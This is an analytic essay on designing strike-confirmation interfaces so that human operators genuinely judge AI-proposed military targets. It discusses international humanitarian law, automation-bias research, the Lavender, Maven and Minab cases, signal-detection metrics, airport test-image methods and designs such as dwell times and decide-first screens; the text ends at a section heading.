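# Designing Strike Confirmation So That a Human Actually Decides

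## What strike confirmation is and how approval becomes a formality

Strike confirmation is the step in which a person must approve a machine's proposed attack before the weapon engages. Many proposals for autonomous and AI-assisted weapons rely on it. Software may search an area, recognise people and vehicles, and recommend an attack, but a human operator approves or refuses it.

The safeguard depends on the operator's attention. An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen delays the attack by a few seconds but does very little to protect the person in the picture. Perfunctory approval means approving a strike without weighing the evidence about the particular target, and designers have proposed a range of measures to prevent it. Some slow the operator down, or make the operator judge the image before seeing the machine's answer. Others display the machine's uncertainty or the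 evidence against the strike, add a checklist for signs of surrender and injury, or bring in a second person. How well any of these could work depends on what the operator sees when deciding, what the law requires at that moment, and why operators stop paying attention.

### One confirmation from start to finish

A drone is watching a tree line after a firefight. Its detection software picks a warm, upright shape out of the video and draws a box around it. A classifier then labels the shape with one of the categories it learned in training, perhaps "armed combatant", and usually adds a score. Another program matches the detection to a weapon within range and proposes an attack. The operator, who may be many kilometres away, sees a cropped image, the label, a position on a map and two controls, one to approve the attack and one to refuse it.

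A good deal of information has been lost by then. The crop may leave out the white cloth on the ground two metres away. The label can only be one of the categories the developers chose, and if they trained the classifier to separate armed from unarmed people, it cannot return "armed, but giving up". The picture is also a few seconds old, and the man in it can drop his rifle after the operator presses the button but before the munition arrives.

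An operator can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval is approving an attack on a protected person, meaning anyone the law forbids attacking, mainly civilians and people out of the fight. A false refusal is refusing an attack on a lawful target. False refusals can also have victims, because a fighter the operator spares may go on to kill someone, so a design that simply made operators refuse more often would not count as a success.

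Confirmation differs from a veto, where the weapon proceeds unless somebody stops it. In a 2016 chapter on human supervisory control of weapons, the roboticist Noel Sharkey ranked five arrangements from the most human control to the least. In the first, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. In the second, a person chooses from a machine's list of targets. In the third, a person approves the machine's single choice, in the fourth, a person has limited time to veto it, and in the fifth, no person is involved. Strike confirmation is the third arrangement, and Sharkey worried that operators using it come to accept the computer's proposal and stop searching for anything that contradicts it.

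### What the law demands at that moment

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who is hors de combat, French for "out of the fight". This means a person who is in the enemy's power, has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or otherwise so incapacitated by wounds or sickness that he cannot defend himself. In every case, he is protected only while he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape.

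Article 41 covers people whom the attacker recognises, or *should* recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. An operator who approved without looking therefore cannot plead that he noticed nothing if a reasonable look would have shown raised hands. The definition also depends much more on what a person is doing or suffering now than on who he is. A classifier can correctly label someone an enemy soldier even though attacking him is unlawful because he surrendered ten seconds ago.

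Article 57 adds duties of precaution. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is neither civilian nor under special protection. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. States generally read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations, which leaves a lot of room for argument about how long an operator under fire should spend examining an image. The duty to cancel continues after approval, so an interface that ends the operator's role once they press the button makes that duty hard to perform.

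The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. The ban on attacking people hors de combat still binds them as customary law, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the core duties of verification and cancellation as customary too.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a human who decides is a decision-support system. People who use such systems, in medicine and aviation as well as in the military, tend to follow the machine's output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes it as a kind of offloading, in which users monitor both the system and the task less than the system's accuracy or the stakes warrant.

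The bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. For example, the label reads "armed combatant" and the operator approves the strike, although the image shows a man with empty hands above his head. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the system normally displays a warning when it detects a child near the target. One day it misses a child, and the operator, who has learned to wait for warnings, does not scan the image for children. Both errors end in a false approval, but they need somewhat different remedies, because the operator already has the evidence needed to avoid a commission error but must search for it, without a prompt, to avoid an omission error.

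Kahn and colleagues also describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. They cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. Teaching operators only to distrust the machine could lead to the same error.

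Automation bias and perfunctory approval overlap but differ. An operator with four seconds per case may approve everything while doubting half of it, which is perfunctory but not biased. Another may study an image for a full minute and still mistake a shovel for a rifle because they read the label first. More time would help the first operator but might not help the second.

### Why approving becomes the easy thing to do

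One important reason approval becomes a formality is that the machine is usually right, which is awkward because everyone wants it to be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If one proposal in fifty is wrong, an operator who checks every case carefully will find that forty-nine of every fifty checks change nothing, and checking will soon feel like a delay.

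Fielded systems have not always been that accurate. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, the US military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and Maven has changed a lot since, but the gap between good and bad conditions probably matters more here than the averages. An operator who has learned to trust the system on clear days keeps trusting it in fog, when the screen may look the same. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar point that machine-learning models continue to produce confident but wrong outputs outside the conditions they were trained for. The paper also argues that automation bias is strongest in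 the conditions that make autonomy militarily attractive. That is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measurement, and the group campaigns for tighter rules.

As the number of proposals grows, the operator has less time to review each one. In a four-hour shift, fifty proposals allow nearly five minutes each, while five hundred allow less than half a minute. Commanders buy decision-support systems largely to raise the number of targets they can handle, so a system that achieves this shortens the time for each case unless they add operators at the same rate.

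Then there is pressure to proceed, some of which comes from the enemy, as when a target may be about to fire or to disappear into a building. Some of it comes from the operator's own side. A refusal holds up people who are waiting, and the operator may have to explain it to a superior, while nobody asks for an explanation of an approval that matches the machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the need to decide faster on an automated battlefield could push officers to hand decisions to systems that they know make errors. They also place most of the responsibility with people: they treat the bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training, and they make an exception for standing procedures that tell operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. (In their own experiment, West Point cadets were less prone to the bias than members of the public.)

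The screen layout can also encourage approval by making refusal more work, for example when approval takes one click but refusal opens a form for giving a reason. A highlighted "approve" button, or a queue that shows the next case only after a decision, has a similar but milder effect. Designers may make these choices without wanting careless approvals. In ordinary software they routinely remove clicks from the most common action, and when a machine is mostly correct, that action is approval.

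### What a genuine judgment requires

Writers on human control of weapons mostly agree on what an approval needs to count as a decision. In a June 2026 letter to Congress, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the signatories asked that a human operator approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment" and that no operator merely rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. In a 2015 primer on meaningful human control, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre called for informed and conscious decisions, enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and tested weapons and trained operators. Sharkey added awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, active mental participation, and a means of stopping the attack quickly.

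Four conditions follow from this. The operator needs information relevant to the particular person, including information the machine did not use or got wrong. A label and a score are not enough, because they only repeat the proposal. The operator also needs enough time to examine that information, not just to read the label. Judging it well takes training, rest and a manageable workload, since an extra minute will not help an operator who cannot tell a wounded man from a man lying in ambush on a thermal image. Finally, the operator must be free to refuse in practice, which means that a refusal stops the attack and does not damage the operator's career.

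Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another, and interface design can address only some of them. A screen can supply information and protect a minimum amount of time for the decision, but it can do much less about a commander who treats every refusal as a failure of nerve.

### Lavender: a disputed twenty seconds

The best-known allegation of cursory approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to search for suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to these sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

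The Israeli army denied this. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin in 2024, conclude that the story of operators having only seconds to decide was likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

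The twenty-second figure is therefore a contested claim by anonymous sources and would be a poor basis for a design. The rival explanation is also worrying. If commanders set a low bar for how sure the system must be, an operator can follow the rules carefully and still approve attacks on many wrongly identified people. More time on each case would not correct this, because the mistake lies in the standard the operator applies.

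### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

Maven has a longer public record. The Pentagon began it in the 2010s as a project to find objects in drone video, and Palantir took it over after Google withdrew in 2018. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has acknowledged using it for strikes in Iraq in early 2024. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, notes that this was the first such public statement about individual strikes, and that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the Iraq strikes.

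By 2026 the Maven Smart System did much more than label video. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, in that war it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, picked the unit best placed to hit a given target, and generated plans of attack, including the choice of munition. The system runs Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that it helped to generate and prioritise targets. Defense One (2026) cautions against thinking Claude is in charge, since it is one component of a larger system.

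Nobody seriously disputes the gain in speed. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that Maven had shortened the time needed to synchronise targeting in the war, and that its number of users had quadrupled. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, one Army corps used Maven and about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. Stanley says the system amplifies human judgment. That may well be true of the twenty, who see more than their predecessors did. But each of the two thousand could also have noticed that a target looked wrong, and the public record does not show how much time the twenty spend on each target.

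### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026 a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Turse (2026) reports in *Pentagon Report* that at least 175 people died and that a Pentagon report attributed the strike to an American "targeting error". The military had still not officially accepted responsibility by September, when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) described changes to the military's procedures.

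The error probably came from outdated targeting data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show walls had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. It also reported a preliminary finding that the planners may have used outdated data. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, according to officials. Their observations never reached the military's main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

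The role of AI is much less clear. According to Chennamkulath, the Pentagon's investigators listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes, along with compressed timelines and the wrong classification of the site, but the Pentagon has not released the full investigation. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) also holds the Pentagon responsible, and compares Minab with two earlier American strikes, on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and on a misidentified group of civilians there in 2021. Mistakes of this kind can clearly happen without AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but brought it into operational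 decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This seems the most defensible reading of the public evidence, though it remains unknown how many checks the speed prevented at Minab.

Minab was a strike on a building, so it is an imperfect guide to confirming attacks on individuals, but it exposes a limit that applies to both. Semafor points out that reviewers who had the outdated information and did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A conscientious operator at the final step would probably have approved the strike. Different information could have changed the decision, such as the analysts' observations or an automatic comparison with public maps. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, reports that targeting experts have since proposed such comparisons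 as one remedy. Central Command has moved in that direction and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. This could catch outdated records, but it also gives operators another system whose lack of warnings they may take as evidence that a target is valid.

The strike intensified the debate in Washington. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. The commission put Abraham's Lavender article on the record. The testimony shows that the concern has reached legislators,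 but it is not evidence of how operators behave.

### What the rules ask of an interface

The main U.S. rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 edition required that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A short passage also required interfaces to be understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet all three interface requirements and still present a single large "approve" button under a label.

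The directive is also easy to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the two congressional committees that write the annual defence bill, objects that the key phrase has no definition and that the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The Trump administration updated it in 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that Senator Ruben Gallego had written to ask the Secretary of Defense how the new version would protect Americans from autonomous weapons, and that he expected it to increase the risk to civilians. The update may have changed the 2023 passage on interfaces.

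Two international texts address automation bias by name. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative of 2023 that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train the personnel who use or approve the use of military AI so that they understand its limits and can mitigate the risk of automation bias. The provision does not cover the design of the screen those personnel use.

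The other text is a provisional draft from May 2025, produced in the UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This is the broadest of the three, because "measures" could include interface features and "detect" suggests that somebody should test whether operators are really judging. But the clause doesn't specify any measures, so a state could comply with a locked button, a second confirmer or a lecture, and a weapons developer couldn't learn from the clause which of them works.

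The clause is also not about to become law. When the convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a stronger text.

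## How to measure whether the human adds anything

To detect automation bias, as the UN draft asks, a government would first have to decide what to measure. The approval rate is the obvious candidate, but it is not enough on its own, because an operator who approves 99 of 100 proposed attacks may be approving them without scrutiny or may have received 99 sound proposals.

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 attacks, 50 of them on protected people. A perfect operator refuses those 50 and approves the other 950, an approval rate of 95%. A bored operator who refuses every twentieth proposal without looking has the same approval rate, but on average stops only two or three of the 50 wrongful attacks.

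Counting correct decisions doesn't help either, because protected people are rare in the queue and an operator who approves everything will usually be right. If 50 of 1,000 proposed attacks are wrongful, that operator is right 95% of the time. One who studies each case, stops 30 of the wrongful attacks and mistakenly refuses 48 lawful ones is right only about 93% of the time.

### Telling judgment from caution

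A useful measure has to treat protected people and lawful targets separately. Let H be the share of protected people the operator refuses to attack, and F the share of lawful targets the operator refuses to attack. H should be high and F low. Neither means much alone, since an operator can bring H up to 1 by refusing every strike.

Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for decisions on uncertain evidence, turns H and F into two other numbers. The first is discrimination, or how well the operator tells protected people from lawful targets:

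d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The second is the decision threshold, or how much doubt the operator needs before refusing:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Gains near the extremes are harder to make, and they count for more after the conversion. Going from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for about four times as much as going from 0.50 to 0.60.

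The theory assumes that each case gives the operator some amount of doubt. Protected people cause more doubt on average than lawful targets, but the two groups overlap, because a wounded man can look like a man in ambush. The operator refuses whenever the doubt passes a cut-off. d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, so a d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell the groups apart. c is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the averages, and it is negative if the cut-off lies below. The higher c is, the more doubt the operator needs to refuse.

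The table applies this to the 1,000 proposals.

| Operator | H | F | d′ | c | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | – | – | 50 | 0 |
| Refuses one in twenty at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.6 | 48 | 48 |
| Examines each case | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 20 | 48 |
| Same operator, more cautious | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 7 | 190 |
| Better judge | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 48 |

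(The first row has no d′ because z is infinite at exactly 0.)

The last two operators both leave about seven false approvals. The cautious one is no better than before at telling protected people from valid targets, but refuses on weaker doubt, which adds 142 false refusals. The better judge adds no extra false refusals. A trial that counted only the protected people saved would rate the two equally, so it could not distinguish an interface that improved operators' judgment from one that only frightened them into refusing more often.

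More caution may still be the right choice. The operator in the third row saves 30 protected people and makes 48 false refusals, or about 1.6 for each person saved. Saving each of the next 13 people takes about 11 more false refusals. Statistics can't settle whether that is acceptable, because it depends on what the spared fighters would go on to do and on what the law requires in case of doubt.

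The example also shows why even a good operator may come under pressure to refuse less. Of the roughly 78 refusals in the third row, 48 are mistakes. A commander who reviewed them would find that about six in ten were wrong and might conclude that the operator was timid, even though the operator had prevented 30 unlawful attacks.

### Random advice in a simulated drone task

The table takes the operator's discrimination as given, but a machine's advice can make it worse. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 558 people in two studies, 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online.

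Each participant flew twelve simulated drone missions. In each mission, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on every photograph marking the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence, and a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also warned that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not assume that refusing to fire was safe.

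The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it analysed no images. The researchers had programmed it to disagree with the participant in half the missions, whether or not the participant was right.

Participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online when the robot disagreed with them, but almost never when it agreed. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online, but in the missions where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%. The online figure is worse than chance, which can happen because participants were usually right the first time, so a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong.

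The robot's humanlike form made little difference. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when the disagreement came in a text box, which is much closer to what a strike operator would see. Participants gave up an answer of "enemy" more readily than an answer of "civilian", which is mildly reassuring because it means they were easier to talk out of an attack than into one.

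These participants committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, and they could take as long as they liked. But they could not look at the marked photographs again, so extra time only let them think harder about a fading memory. The online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who believes the robot is better at the task and cannot check its answer has a decent reason to defer. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people behave when they cannot check, but weaker evidence about an operator who can replay the video. An operator who gets only a cropped still and a label is probably somewhere in between.

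Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful, and they call for studies with military personnel.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In their experiment, Kahn and colleagues studied people closer to those who would do the job. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same survey in 2022.

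Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They had either ten or seven seconds. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those shares include trials in which the AI was right, where following its advice could not cause this error. For trials in which the AI was wrong, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups estimates 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. By either measure, cadets made this error about half as often as civilians.

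The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably much too high, and they make rejecting correct advice look like a far bigger problem than following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the advice only if they switched their answer. The number of trials they analysed is also about what one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice, not just those in which the AI contradicted the participant. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

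Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's quality. They may be right, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because chance decided whether each was correct. The cadets were responding to the description, which is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that an exaggerated test report could mislead cadets more than it would civilians.

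The study also cannot show that military training made the difference between the groups. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also knew more about AI and answered three years after the civilians.

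The survey tested commission errors but not omission errors. Also, an aircraft's tail can be checked against the guide, but no guide can settle whether a blurred figure with one arm up is surrendering.

The cadets' 8% and the drone task's 58% and 67% are calculated over different sets of cases, so the gap between them doesn't show that the cadets were unusually independent. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at cases where the robot contradicted the participant. The wrong-advice trials in the West Point study also include people who had already picked the same wrong answer and so could not switch to it. Some of the gap may still be real, most likely because the aircraft task came with a guide for checking the answer.

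### Same accuracy, different errors

An interface can also move people's decision threshold without visibly changing how well they do the task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 British adults sets of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and asked whether each set contained a particular theme.

One group worked without AI. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The first of these got only the recommendation, the second also got an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third also got tools for exploring alternative interpretations. A fifth group used what Benk and Miller call a hypothesis-driven design, which let people explore the evidence and its ambiguities but never recommended an answer. Everyone did ten rounds with feedback and then ten without.

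Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than the group without AI did. Their threshold was lower by 0.19 with the bare recommendation, 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with the explanation. The hypothesis-driven group's threshold stayed close to that of the group without AI, but its members took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got a bare recommendation.

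Readily accepting a theme corresponds, in strike confirmation, to readily accepting a proposed target. This means a *higher* c, because c as defined above measures how much doubt an operator needs before refusing. Suppose the largest of these shifts carried over to the operator who examines each case in the table. False approvals would rise from 20 to about 27, while false refusals would fall from 48 to about 22. Total errors would fall, so a commander watching an accuracy figure would see an improvement even though about seven more protected people would come under attack.

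That calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether a shift measured on word puzzles carries over to targeting. Ten rounds per person also give a coarse estimate of d′, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that discrimination was the same. Benk and Miller found experts just as susceptible as novices, but their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle, so the finding is weak evidence about trained image analysts. The method is more useful here than the size of the effect. Anyone testing a confirmation screen should report both kinds of error, because a single accuracy score can miss this kind of change.

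### Test targets at airports

These researchers could all count errors because they knew the right answers. In real operations, an investigation may eventually expose a false approval, but usually nobody finds out whether a man the operator spared was a fighter. One way around this is to place test targets, which are cases with known answers, in the operator's queue.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with fake threats. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that this usually happens to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray again without it, since the bag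 might also contain a real weapon; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system records whether the screener caught each fake, and the European Union requires extra training for anyone whose score falls too low.

The fakes also make threats less rare, which matters because people tend to miss rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a laboratory baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute the problem to a shift in response tendency, or a change of threshold. In a strike queue the protected person is the rare item, so the same shift would make operators less ready to refuse a strike as the machine improved and protected people became rarer in the queue.

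The airport system measures screeners' performance fairly well. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. When the fakes were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. The scores also predicted how screeners did when the airport sent people through with real prohibited items. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended reliability is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 fakes per screener, according to the formula that fitted the airport's data.

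The usual score is the hit rate, H. It leaves out the false-alarm rate, F, so a screener can raise it by flagging every second bag. Hofer and Schwaninger analyzed X-ray screening data and advised against relying on the hit rate alone. They recommended using d′ together with A′, a related measure, because their data did not quite fit the bell-curve model behind d′. Some systems show complete stored images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can also count false alarms. A strike queue would likewise need test cases that include both lawful targets and protected people.

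Another difficulty is making the fakes realistic. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images, the screeners judged about a third unrealistic. In some, for instance, the fake seemed to pass through another object, or a gun lay on top of a purse, where no terrorist would leave it. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the fake lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fakes, and they would probably catch fewer real weapons. A surrendering man edited into live drone video could be recognizable as fake for similar reasons, such as a shadow at the wrong angle or a position where nobody would surrender.

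### Whether test targets improve detection

Test targets might improve people's performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T among Ls. A T appeared in only 10% of the ordinary trials. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials, each containing a T and followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary ones. The rest got their 50 extra trials in one block, half of them with a T. Both arrangements helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed very rare, so the students were searching better and not just saying yes more often.

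Earlier results were more mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried for the same problem. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

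In later experiments, Becker and colleagues had students look for a T or an O, and varied how often each letter appeared in the test trials. The benefit was mostly for the letter that appeared often. Eye tracking suggested this was because the test trials drew people's eyes towards shapes like the one they had been seeing, without making them inspect more of the screen. If strikes work the same way, test targets full of raised hands would teach operators to spot raised hands but do little to help them notice a wounded man lying still. The designers would have to include every form of surrender and incapacity they cared about, and would probably miss some.

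### Test targets with live weapons

If airport staff mix up a fake item and a real one, someone has to take a second look at a suitcase. In a strike system, the software would have to ensure that approving a test target fires nothing, even though the screen looks exactly as it does for a real attack. If the software mistook a test for a real attack, a munition would go to whatever coordinates the test case contained. It could also treat a real attack as a test without alerting anyone, and soldiers waiting for support would not get it.

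Operators would also know that some of their cases were fake, as airport screeners do. This should usually keep them alert, but an operator who sees a man with his hands up and thinks "that's one of the tests" might refuse for the wrong reason, or approve to see what happens. Test cases also take time away from real ones, so commanders would be tempted to switch the tests off during heavy fighting, when they would most need the results.

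Small samples are also a problem. An operator who handles fifty proposals in a four-hour shift, 3% of them test targets, would need nearly 70 shifts to see 100 test targets. An operator who handles five hundred in the same time would need about seven shifts, but would have less than half a minute for each case. So the slow queue, where operators have time to be careful, would be the hardest to evaluate. Pooling results across many operators would help evaluate a screen design, but not an individual operator.

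Routine neglect can also undermine such a programme. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's auditors, found that some airports had run without threat image projection for long periods because the software did not work with new X-ray machines. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results at all for 2013. The US Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, also tested screeners by sending people through with prohibited items. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran these tests at 40 airports in 2015 than when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports had trouble finding people the screeners would not recognise. A military unit that tested its own operators would face the same temptation to go easy on them, and its results would probably be classified.

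A safer option is to replay recordings of cases that investigators have already resolved or actors have staged, using the operators' normal workstations with the weapon link physically disconnected. The operators would know that nobody could die, so the results would show their best performance rather than their performance in the fourth hour of a real shift. But best-case results can still rule out a design. If operators cannot tell surrendering men from fighters on a given screen with no weapon attached and nobody waiting for their decision, there is little reason to expect their confirmation to protect anyone in combat.

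## Making the operator wait or decide first

An operator who reads the label and presses "approve" can finish a case in a second or two. Designers can prevent this with a dwell time, which locks the approval control for a minimum period, or by having operators decide first, recording their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. Both are forms of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for any design that makes a person think before accepting a recommendation.

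### How the two designs work

A dwell time locks the approval control for, say, fifteen seconds after a proposal appears. The operator sees the usual video, map and label, but the control is grey and a countdown runs. During the countdown, the operator can zoom in, replay the last minute or look at the ground around the target. The control unlocks when the countdown ends, whether or not the operator has looked at anything.

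In a decide-first design, the operator sees the video and the map without a label or score, and records "lawful target", "protected" or "can't tell" before the system shows its recommendation. If the recommendation differs from the operator's answer, the screen can return the operator to the video before the final choice.

This design is harder to use for strike confirmation because, if every case in the queue is a proposed attack, the operator knows what the machine recommends before seeing the label. To hide the recommendation, the designers would have to mix in either test targets or people the machine did not propose to attack, and reviewing those people would add work.

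Designers can put a delay before the machine's recommendation, when the operator has only the evidence to look at, or after it, when the operator already has the machine's label in mind. The delay can be fixed, or it can be longer when the risk is higher, such as near a hospital. But if the delay varies with risk, the operator will take a short one as a sign that the machine found nothing wrong. If the delay is instead based on the machine's confidence, operators will give the least scrutiny to the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

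Another variant locks only the approval control and leaves refusal available from the start. An operator who can already see raised hands can refuse without waiting, and refusal becomes easier than approval, which reverses the common layout. But a hurried operator might refuse just to clear the screen, which would lower the threshold for refusing without making the operator better at telling valid targets from invalid ones.

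Finally, the system can require the operator to write a reason, such as what in the video shows that this person is fighting. This is harder to do by reflex than waiting, but that advantage is lost if operators start pasting the same sentence into every case.

### Habit or effort

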